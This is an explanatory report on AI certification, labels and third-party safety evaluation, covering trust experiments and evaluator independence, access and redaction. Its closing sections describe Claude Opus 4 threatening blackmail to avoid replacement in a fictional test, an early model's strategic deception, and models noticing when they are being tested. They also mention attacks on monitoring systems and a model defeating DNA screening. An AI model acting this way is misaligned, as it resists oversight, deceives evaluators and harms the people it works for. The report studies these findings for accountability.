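### Who should hand out the certificate?

Blösser and Weihrauch compared approval of four possible AI certifiers in an experiment with 404 people, matched to the British population by age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant read about one certifier, which was either a government institution, an NGO, a commercial auditor, or the company itself declaring that it met an industry standard. All participants read that the certifier would test AI decisions against the same international rules. They then rated their approval of that certifier from 1 to 7 for eight uses of AI, including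 allocating social housing, predicting crime, reading medical scans and pricing insurance.

Among the four certifiers, the government scored 4.79, the NGO 4.47, the commercial auditor 4.19 and self-declaration 4.17. Only the government's leads over the commercial auditor and self-declaration were statistically significant. These leads came from the health and safety uses, since the four certifiers scored about the same for finance and social benefits. Blösser and Weihrauch chose the United Kingdom partly because its people have little trust in their government, so the choice of country is unlikely to explain why the government scored highest.

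Commercial audits and companies vouching for themselves tied for the lowest approval, which weakens the hope that paid auditors will settle disputes about AI. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that participants may not have understood the difference, or may have imagined that self-declaring companies have an ethics board. Either way, the result affects how to interpret the 89% in the Verasight poll, where respondents could picture whatever third party they liked. When British participants read that the third party was a commercial firm, their approval was barely above the midpoint of the scale.

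Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024), in *How to Certify AI*, showed 203 people in Germany invented certificates that varied in several features, and estimated how much each feature contributed to trust. The certifying organisation mattered most. How often the system was certified and which criteria applied had a moderate effect, and self-certification had almost no effect. For risky uses, people put more trust in a certificate for the AI application itself than in one for how the company develops or manages AI.

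### Do labels raise trust?

A certification label is meant to save users from having to read the audit. Scharowski and colleagues used an existing label, the Digital Trust Label of the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation. A digital service earns the label by passing an audit on 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.

The 302 Swiss participants each chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and then rated the same systems again, assuming the systems had earned it. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 in the high-stakes cases and from 67 to 73 in the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems rose by 8 points in the high-stakes cases and 5 in the low-stakes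 ones. The effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.51 standard deviations, which is small to medium. Among the 66 people who chose the hiring system, willingness to use it rose from 36 to 64.

The study probably overestimates these gains. It had no control group, and between the two ratings the researchers asked people how important the label's criteria were and whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. Seventy-one per cent said it would, and they would then have looked inconsistent if they had repeated their first rating. The foundation that owns the label also contributed 2,500 Swiss francs to the cost of the sample, although the researchers designed and analysed the study independently.

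De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the problem of repeated ratings by showing the label to only some participants. Participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to screen applicants, then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The first study had 128 unpaid participants, recruited through social media and direct messages. Two-thirds lived in Germany, and their average age was 28. Those who saw a label rated their trust in the system's competence 0.95 points higher, and their willingness to use it 1.10 points higher, than those who did not.

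The second study recruited 232 people in the same way and compared two labels, each consisting of a logo and a paragraph of explanation. The simple label raised trust in the system's competence by 2.06 points. The other, which also listed the seven requirements for trustworthy AI from the European Commission's expert group, raised it by 2.63 points. Both effects are very large for such short labels.

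The third study is the most reliable. It had 846 participants, recruited through a paid survey platform to resemble the British population, and used the more detailed label. Each person rated two AI systems in turn. Half saw the label on the first system only, and the other half saw no label. The table shows average trust in each system's competence.

| | Group that saw a label on the first system | Group that saw no labels |
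|---|---|---|
| **First system** | 5.06 | 4.27 |
| **Second system (unlabelled for everyone)** | 3.92 | 4.21 |

The label raised trust by 0.79 points, less than a third of its effect in the second study. The most likely reason is the change of sample. People who answer a researcher's message on social media may be more eager to help, or quicker to guess what the researcher hopes to find. The effect is still substantial, and the label also raised willingness to use the system by 0.64.

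As the second row shows, people who had just seen a labelled system trusted the unlabelled one about 0.3 points less than people who had seen no labels, and were less willing to use it by about the same amount. The researchers did not check in any of the three studies whether participants had noticed or understood the label.

In *In seal we trust?*, a preregistered online study, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that seals did not generally change people's trust in an AI system. Trust rose only among people who trusted the institution that had issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals that verified the AI system, but they understood this kind least.

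### Why the results differ

Who issues the label explains much of the difference between these studies. De Almeida and colleagues told participants in the third study that a specialist foundation had awarded the label, that a panel of experts had checked the system, and that the criteria came from the European Commission's expert group. Scharowski and colleagues also used a label backed by a non-profit foundation. Most people would have no reason to distrust either issuer. A label seems to pass on trust that people already have in its issuer, so it cannot help much if they have none.

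Participants in the third de Almeida study who saw no label read that some AI systems have a certification label, and that this one "has not received a certification label". That wording makes the missing label look like a failure and may have widened the gap between the groups. Shops and websites rarely point out that a product lacks a certificate.

Some researchers prefer the "trust tipping point" explanation, in which a label's effect depends on how trustworthy the system already seems. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports that Wischnewski's team explained its result this way, and says the theory predicts that labels help moderately trustworthy systems most and do little at either extreme. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) instead says that labels raise trust only below some threshold. For systems that people distrust, the first version predicts a weak effect and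 the second a strong one.

The evidence is mixed on whether labels increase trust more for high-stakes AI systems than for low-stakes ones. Swiss participants gained more trust in the high-stakes systems, which they had trusted less to begin with. In the third de Almeida study, participants also had less trust in the competence of high-stakes systems, such as a hiring tool, than of low-stakes ones, such as a music recommender, but the label helped both about equally.

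Both teams that found a benefit also explained what the label meant. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* cites an older study that found no effect, possibly because people did not know or understand the label. An unexplained logo in an app may also have no effect.

Most of these studies measure opinions of imaginary systems, and opinions can change without behaviour changing. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked to a chatbot designed to agree with them, and some saw a banner warning of this. The warning made them trust the chatbot slightly less, by at most 0.18 standard deviations, and rate it as slightly less objective, but it had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced them. A notice saying only that they were talking to an AI did not change their opinion of the chatbot.

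### Wanting an audit and believing it

People who support audits in a poll are supporting a rule before anyone knows the results. Someone who thinks AI companies are reckless may want independent reviews to expose them, while someone who thinks the dangers are exaggerated may want the same reviews to end the panic. Both count towards the 89%, but whatever an audit of a particular model finds will disappoint one of them.

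People who dislike a result tend to think worse of the procedure that produced it, as the Swedish experiments on public decisions showed. In the Verasight poll, 43% thought AI companies had designed the regulations they proposed for themselves mainly for their own benefit, and 9% thought the regulations were mainly for the public's protection. An audit that clears a model would invite the same suspicion if the developer chose and paid the auditor, and people who dislike the finding might dismiss it for that reason.

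Fathom, which has its own plans for governing AI, similarly argues in *AI Governance* that ordinary polls produce easy agreement on abstract principles and do not show what people would give up for them. By that argument, a poll that finds support for audits does not show whether supporters would believe a result they disliked.

The label experiments can't fill this gap, because the labels were nearly always favorable and participants had no stake in the product. No participant had praised MyJob to friends, or lost a job because of it, before learning what the auditors thought.

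Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, did include bad grades. She showed 100 people traffic-light labels that rated invented smart fridges and voice assistants from low to high. Trust, willingness to use the products and the price people put on them all rose with the grade. So people do respond to unfavourable grades, at least for invented products. The chatbot warnings are the closest example of an unwelcome finding about a system people were using, and they changed opinions only slightly.

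None of these polls or experiments ran a proper test, which would ask people what they think of a real AI system, then tell a random half that an independent audit had cleared it and the other half that it had failed. If people found the audit more convincing when the result matched their opinion of the system, support for audits in general would be a poor guide to belief in any one of them.

### Do labels earn the trust they produce?

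How much a label should raise trust depends on how strict the audit was, which users usually can't see. Suppose that half of all AI systems are sound, and that an audit passes 90% of the sound ones and 40% of the unsound ones. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a labelled system is sound:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 0.69$$

If a laxer auditor passes 80% of the unsound systems, the chance that a labelled system is sound is only 0.53, barely above the even odds before the audit, yet the label looks the same as a stricter auditor's. So it was reasonable for the Germans in Kahdan's experiments to care more about the certifying organisation than about the criteria, since the organisation's reputation may be their only clue to how strict it is.

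The same reasoning applies to a missing label. If every system had to take the stricter audit, an unlabelled system would be one that failed, and its chance of being sound would be about 0.14. But if only one system in ten applied, and sound and unsound ones were equally likely to apply, an unlabelled system's chance of being sound would be 0.49, almost the same as before. While certification is voluntary and rare, people who trust a system less because it has no label are treating the missing label as stronger evidence than it is. This is unfair to developers that never applied, perhaps because they could not afford the audit.

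Pfeuffer found that people rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a middling grade. She regards this as a bias, though it is roughly the correct estimate when hardly any products have been audited. Her worry makes more sense once grading is common, because a company with a bad grade could then gain by hiding it. Scharowski and colleagues point out that with a simple pass label, users cannot tell a product that failed from one that was never audited. A compulsory graded label would remove that ambiguity.

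Audits and labels can also lead people to trust things that the auditors never examined. The clearest example is the Swiss label, whose "reliability" criteria include keeping the service running but not how often an AI gets the answer right. Yet people had more trust in an AI that diagnoses illness when they imagined it with the label. In separate interviews with 12 people, some warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 thought that another of the label's headings, "fair user interaction", covered what they had expected. Scharowski and colleagues recommend adding performance figures to the label or publishing them alongside it.

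De Almeida and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why the label worked as well for hiring as for music. Users may assume that the certifiers have already allowed for the greater risk in hiring, though the label did not promise this. The researchers present the result as good news, since one label could then serve many kinds of product. This is convenient for companies that sell AI, but it gives job applicants reason to worry, because a check that is adequate for a playlist may be far too weak for a hiring decision.

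*Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by OwnYourAI, a firm that sells AI services, describes an experiment in which 644 people worked with an AI that identified bacterial infestations. Before using it, participants trusted a certified system more than an uncertified one (3.53 versus 3.19) and were less vigilant towards it (3.67 versus 3.87). After using it, they judged it mainly by how reliable it had been, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect on trust. When a certified system performed badly, it disappointed people more than an uncertified one did, and they lost trust as a result. However, people working with an unreliable system were more likely to follow its correct advice if it was certified.

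In that experiment, people saw how the system performed, so they could correct the first impression the certificate had given them. Users of a chatbot with a safety label could seldom do this. If a model gives dangerous help once in a thousand conversations, most of its users will never see it happen, so they will not learn from experience that they have trusted the label too much.

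## What makes an evaluator's finding believable to outsiders?

Suppose someone has no idea whether an AI system is safe and puts the chance at 50%. Two evaluators test the system. Both pass safe systems 95% of the time, but the lenient one also passes 90% of unsafe systems, while the strict one passes only 20%. If an evaluator reports that the system is safe, Bayes' rule gives the new chance that it really is:

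$$\text{lenient: } \frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.90} \approx 0.51 \qquad\qquad \text{strict: } \frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.20} \approx 0.83$$

The even starting odds cancel out of both fractions. The lenient evaluator's approval raises belief that the system is safe from 50% to only 51%, even though this evaluator is right about safe systems as often as the strict one. An approval is informative only if the evaluator would probably have rejected the system had it been unsafe.

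Outsiders rarely know how strict an evaluator is. If they think it equally likely to be lenient or strict, they should expect it to pass 55% of unsafe systems, and its approval should raise their confidence that a system is safe to only 63%. A strict evaluator that can't show its strictness therefore loses more than half of the effect its approval should have.

Selective publication also makes a finding less believable. Suppose a company hires five strict evaluators, each with a 20% chance of passing an unsafe system, and publishes one favourable report. If the evaluators make their mistakes independently, an unsafe system has a 67% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.8⁵), and a safe one is almost certain to. Someone who knew this should raise their confidence that the system is safe only to 60%, even though every evaluator worked honestly.

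### Evaluators who have said no

The simplest evidence that an evaluator is strict is a record of unwelcome findings, and METR has one. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. According to METR's *Updates*, a running list of its work, its staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

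An evaluator's politeness toward a developer does not prove that it was lenient. In 2026, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, reported that OpenAI's model refused 66% of high-risk biology requests, while the best models refuse more than 90%. The same report, *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, ends by thanking OpenAI's safety team for the opportunity.

Published findings can mislead because outsiders cannot see what was left out. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot in which it assessed risks at several companies together. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any participant could withdraw silently before it had approved the use of its non-public information, so outsiders would not know that it had left. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. The terms were still better than some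 earlier ones, under which METR had to submit certain reports to companies for approval. No company in the pilot had the right to approve the final publication.

### Minimum working conditions

Most evaluators are too new to have much of a record, so outsiders have to look at how they worked. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, issued AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need:

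- enough access to the model, which means at least the ability to put open-ended queries to it and ideally a view of its internal workings;
- enough computing power to explore and repeat tests;
- enough time;
- freedom to choose what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.

AEF-1 also covers conflicts of interest, including pay that depends on the result. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published an account of how it applies each part.

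| Subject | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|
| **Access** | Tests a version as close as possible to the one the public will use, and asks for another without safety filters or safety training. States publicly if its access was too limited. |
| **Conflicts of interest** | Sometimes takes money to cover costs, but never money that depends on the results. Discloses funding either way. |
| **Autonomy** | Chooses its own methods and writes its own public report. |
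| **Methods and results** | Publishes the tests, settings and scores, the versions tested and the dates of access. |
| **Sensitive information** | Withholds hazardous details and trade secrets, but does not let developers hide poor results. States whether omissions affect its conclusions. |

The standard is voluntary, and an evaluator can meet every condition and still be wrong. It is useful mainly because it lets readers see where an evaluation fell short of it.

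Adan and colleagues note that the organisations that drafted AEF-1 mostly had the necessary resources already. AEF-1 helps a reader judge a particular evaluation, but it does not address who can get the access to run one. A university team in Nairobi could follow every rule about autonomy and disclosure and still fall short on computing power. Readers would then have good reason to put less weight on its reassuring findings, but not to think the team less honest.

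### Money and favours

METR's funding is unusually free of conflicts of interest. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR relies on donations and accepts no pay for its evaluations. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. But it depends on AI companies for models. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners that have given it access and tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of a model. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this kind of arrangement "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

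Readers can tell from this disclosure where pressure on METR would come from, but not how far to discount its findings. Because METR charges no fee, a company can't pressure it by cutting payment, but the company can decline to share its next model.

Adan and colleagues make a similar distinction when they rate the independence of evaluation projects. They treat a grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but free credits from a provider as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. In the twelve African projects they examined, teams that designed their own tests without controlling the computing power and model access never had more than partial independence. This result largely follows from their definition of partial independence, which is controlling design and publication while relying on resources that somebody else can withdraw.

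Accenture has a more ordinary conflict. Its evaluators will work inside Anthropic under a partnership the two firms announced in September 2026, while Accenture also works with a different part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR found no mention of the possible conflict in the firms' press releases. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's questions, and Accenture referred NPR to the releases. The announcements gave sceptics no reason to think Accenture's evaluators would be strict, though they may be. Commercial auditors also start with little public goodwill, since British survey participants approved of them hardly more than of companies that certify themselves.

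Several proposals would loosen these ties. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and would impose a waiting period on people moving between an AI company and an audit firm in either direction. They would also standardise the terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor, which would deal with the case of the five evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate whoever pays from whoever evaluates. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests doing this through a common AI Assessment Fund that the leading AI companies would pay into. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, would start the fund by bringing in its founding members.

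With a common fund, no evaluator would depend on the company it was testing. The industry would still be paying, however, and could let the fund shrink if evaluators embarrassed companies too often. METR's donors have no such motive, but the article in Tech Policy Press argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field.

### Access

Evaluators who see only the public product can miss dangers behind its safeguards. SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol included a task about getting genetic sequences past the screening tools of companies that make DNA to order. The version OpenAI intended to release refused the task. A version without the filters or trained refusals found a known way around one commercial screening tool in the large majority of attempts, though SecureBio judged the method inconvenient for a real attacker. Testers with only the release version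 would have seen the refusal but not what a user could get from the model after a successful jailbreak.

Brundage and colleagues write that most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products. Companies grant deeper access through private contracts whose terms the public rarely sees and can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether the evaluators publish it.

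The law could settle some questions about how much access evaluators get. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, has welcomed draft EU rules on what the European Commission may demand when it evaluates a general-purpose model. The AI Act mentions access through a programming interface and further technical means, including source code. The draft adds the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the infrastructure it runs on, and whatever access the company gives its own employees. The Institute argues that tests through an interface alone can't find some of the most serious risks, and that precise wording makes a long legal dispute over access less likely.

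A government body without such powers depends on goodwill, much as METR does. In September 2026, the press reported that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get new models. An institute in that position can test only publicly available models.

An evaluator who tests a model on its developer's servers also reveals the test questions to the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) therefore argues that evaluators need protection from developers as much as developers need it from them. Without that protection, outsiders have trouble trusting the evaluators' independence or their results.

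### Time

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that schedule, but then got only four days. Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. NPR learned all this from SecureBio's own disclosure. AEF-1 is most useful in disclosures like this one, because few readers would otherwise have known that four days was short.

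Testing time has been short in other cases too. SecureBio had access to OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.5 only from 2 to 9 April 2026. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and he expects this to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

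Testers who run out of time may miss a dangerous ability that the model has, as the less well-equipped testers of GPT-4 Turbo did, but they are much less likely to find one that isn't there. If haste raised the strict evaluator's pass rate for unsafe systems from 20% to 50%, its approval would leave people 66% confident that a system is safe, instead of 83%. Its warnings would lose much less credibility. People who learn that the testers had four days should therefore discount reassuring results more than alarming ones.

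### Competence and valid tests

Outsiders find it harder to judge an evaluator's competence than its independence, because judging competence takes some expertise. They can at least ask whether the testers know the field. SecureBio, for example, had specialists in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics question GPT-5.6 Sol by hand, as well as running its standard tests. Companies also want outside expertise, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025) lists it as one purpose of third-party assessment. When a single auditor knows too little, Brundage and colleagues suggest using subcontractors or a consortium.

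Local knowledge also matters. In the 2025 joint exercise for which Kenyan researchers translated test data, automated judges scored answers least reliably in Kiswahili. A good score in Kiswahili is therefore weak evidence that the system is safe for people who speak it, even if the testers did everything else well.

Skilled testers can also use bad tests. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks used to score language models. They found recurring problems in what the benchmarks measured, in the tasks and in the scoring, and concluded that these problems undermined the claims researchers based on the scores. For example, a "safety" benchmark may measure only whether a model declines rude requests, and the public would then learn very little about the model's safety from a high score, even an accurate one.

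Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that the problem grows as testers move from a model to a whole system and then to several systems working together, because each step adds more things that can vary.

Developers can also train a model on the test, deliberately or by accident, which raises its score without changing what it can do elsewhere. SecureBio forbids companies to train on its evaluations, keeps the solutions to itself, and reports only summary figures so that developers can't work on particular tasks. It also keeps a separate set of tasks private. If a model does much better on the shared tasks than on the private ones, SecureBio has reason to suspect that the model was trained on the shared ones.

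Keeping benchmarks private may not make every score more reliable. Dave and colleagues built a simulated market of AI companies, customers, regulators and investors, with language models playing some of the organisations. When the simulated evaluators kept their benchmarks private, scores moved closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis for others to test, and the result depends partly on the simulation's assumptions. Outside readers also can't inspect private tests, a drawback the simulation leaves out.

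A model may also notice that it is being tested. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that models now understand their situation so well that researchers are losing the ability to see how they act when they believe nobody is watching. About half of the samples in Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 contained signs of test awareness, which suggests that the worry is practical. Suppose an unsafe model recognises a test half the time and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Even the strict evaluator would then pass 60% of unsafe models, and its approval would raise belief that a model is safe only to 61%.

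That assumption is pessimistic, because a model's awareness that it is being tested does little harm unless the model wants to hide something. Mallen thinks there is strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that evaluation results are still among the best evidence about safety that the industry has. Both men work for organisations that study or test AI, but their claims are modest, and the best available evidence may still be weak.

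### What readers need to know

People can allow for a weakness in an evaluation only if they know about it. NPR reports that companies' system cards often give few details of how testers reached their results, and Stosz called transparency "quite poor overall". Brundage and colleagues write that public documents rarely give exact test conditions or disclose whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result.

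*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard template for reporting evaluations. Evaluators would state who they are and what expertise they have, what they tested and how, what access, time and money they had, how the developer chose them, what conflicts of interest they have, and who reviewed the work. They would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations, including why a score on the test supports a claim about the model's abilities. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry, adds the type of user the test is meant to represent. This matters because a test that imitates an ordinary customer reveals little about what a determined attacker could do.

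The four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* condense much of the information in a full template into a grade, which is quicker to read. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At the second level, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the whole company, including from models it uses only internally. Auditors who reached the fourth level could rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for leading AI developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

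A higher level should mean that an unsafe company has fewer ways to pass. But nobody has measured how many unsafe companies would pass at each level, so readers can rank audits by level without knowing how much to believe each one. An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks when a company changes its model, so Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions expire once the conditions stated for them no longer hold.

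Someone also has to check the grades auditors give themselves. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit from a growing market for audits. But they also know the most about what evaluators lack, and a strict overseer would burden them.

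### When the company removes the evidence

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, met many of the standards' criteria. METR worked on it for about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. It saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research itself, again with great uncertainty.

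METR was also willing to discount impressive evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the whole company.

But Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. According to METR's summary of the redactions, reprinted in German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk freely and could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything those conclusions depended on. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could not describe some of the gaps clearly without revealing what they had contained, so it printed a table of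 the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It concluded that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this serious.

Redaction did the most harm where readers most needed to check the analysis. METR saw no sign of an obstacle that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment, and it had little confidence in this conclusion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) When evaluators are unsure how to read the evidence, other experts might well read it differently, but the redaction kept them from examining this analysis.

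Redactions had been a minor issue in METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic. In October 2025, METR (2025) found that the company's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions on balance. In March, METR (2026) counted five redactions in the risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, each explained in a footnote. Anthropic cited intellectual property for four of them and public safety for the fifth. One of the four contained no intellectual property, though METR agreed that it was commercially sensitive. METR thought that disclosing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. A reader who trusted METR could skip those five passages without worry, which was not possible in November.

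There are still reasons to believe the November estimate. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the evidence changed the evaluators' minds. In a separate review released the same day, METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to write.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is weaker evidence than it seems. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A damaging admission by a company is strong evidence, because an innocent company would hardly ever make one. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and news that its research had doubled in speed might attract investors as much as it worried regulators.

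### The case for secrecy, and some half-measures

McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what was driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

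The safety half of this argument is good and would hold even for a company with no commercial interest in secrecy. But Anthropic has such an interest, and both halves support removing the same passages. Only people who have seen those passages can judge whether safety alone would have justified each cut.

Secrecy is easier to accept in biology, because a test can produce instructions for doing harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) proposes sorting the results of biological tests into those fit for the public, those for trusted experts only, and those that nobody should share. Information would be shared more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so will cause no harm. The scheme comes from the companies, which could use caution as a reason to withhold bad results. SecureBio guards against this by deciding for itself what is hazardous, using a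 fixed set of dangerous topics and advice from academics, civil society and governments. Its public summary reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten a DNA screening tool but left out the method.

Who edits an evaluation matters a good deal. Anthropic and SecureBio both withhold information for safety reasons, but Anthropic was editing an assessment of itself.

Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to let more people check a secret finding without publishing it. Auditors could give the public a summary or a redacted report, and give the full text to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI systems might summarise material that is too sensitive for any auditor to see, but the auditors would then have to trust those systems.

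A second reviewer with clearance to see the redacted evidence would help outsiders more than a longer summary would. If two strict evaluators reach the same favourable verdict independently, belief rises to

$$\frac{0.95^2}{0.95^2 + 0.20^2} \approx 0.96$$

compared with 83% for one. If the second reviewer simply defers to the first, or shares its blind spots, belief should stay near 83%. The gain therefore depends on choosing a reviewer who is likely to disagree, and a company that picks its own reviewers has little reason to do that.

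Each extra reader increases the risk of a leak. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its internet-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a company could reasonably consider these attempts when deciding how many outsiders to let in.

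## How do journalists and commentators treat safety findings?

Most people learn about safety evaluations from the news, and anyone who dislikes a result has a stock reply. If the testers found danger, a critic can say they contrived the test, that the company is advertising how powerful its product is, or that it wants regulations that would hurt smaller rivals. If the testers found the model safe, a critic can call the result "safety-washing", meaning the company tested itself to look responsible. Any of these complaints may be right in a given case. But someone who dismisses every warning as marketing and every reassurance as safety-washing will never learn anything from a company's tests.

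Nobody seems to have published a content analysis of press coverage of AI evaluations. The closest studies examine other aspects of AI coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examines which AI risks the news emphasises in 27 countries, and *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares six countries and finds differences between left-wing and right-wing outlets. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports of actual incidents into 14 themes. Without a content analysis of evaluation coverage, individual cases can show how coverage distorts a finding but not how often this happens.

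### The blackmail test

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. In one test, the model acted as an assistant at an invented firm. It could read emails implying that a newer AI would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails said that the new AI shared its values, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new AI did not share them.

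Anthropic qualified the figure right after giving it. It had designed the scenario so that the model's only options were to accept its replacement or resort to blackmail. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic concluded that extreme actions were rare and hard to elicit in the finished model, though more common than in earlier models, and that its concerns about the model did not amount to a major new risk.

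Headlines about Anthropic's blackmail test left out that the scenario was fictional. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), the BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* and Nolan's *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (2025) could all describe a real event, although Axios explained that the emails were fictional and Nolan's summary mentions a "fictional test". A year later, after Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil, GB News went further with *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil* (Siddell, 2026), which explains only further down that the company was fictional.

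Press coverage of a second finding left out more. Apollo Research, which Anthropic had hired to test an early version of the model, found that this version deceived strategically more than any other leading model it had studied, and advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic attributed the result mostly to that version's readiness to obey harmful instructions, which it later reduced through training. PC Gamer's headline presented Apollo's finding as true of Claude in general.

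Sceptics of the company also had grounds for complaint. Apollo, an outside tester, had issued a warning, but Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the finished model. The company inferred from similar scenarios that the model now behaved roughly like others already on the market, so the public had only its word that the warning no longer applied. The press could have asked about this, but it focused on the blackmail, which made a better story.

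In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Goldman (2025) reported that Anthropic faced a backlash on social media for disclosing what one of its models had done in testing. She worried that other companies would respond by disclosing less. OpenAI had already released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. Goldman wanted companies to publish safety findings with enough context for people to understand them, but admitted that nobody had worked out how to do this.

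### What the 84% measured

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published that June, extended the test to 16 models from several developers. In the version closest to the original, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail 96% of the time. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict between the model's goal and the company's, no model blackmailed anyone. Anthropic said that it had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make two of its own models more likely to misbehave, and that it knew of no such case in real use.

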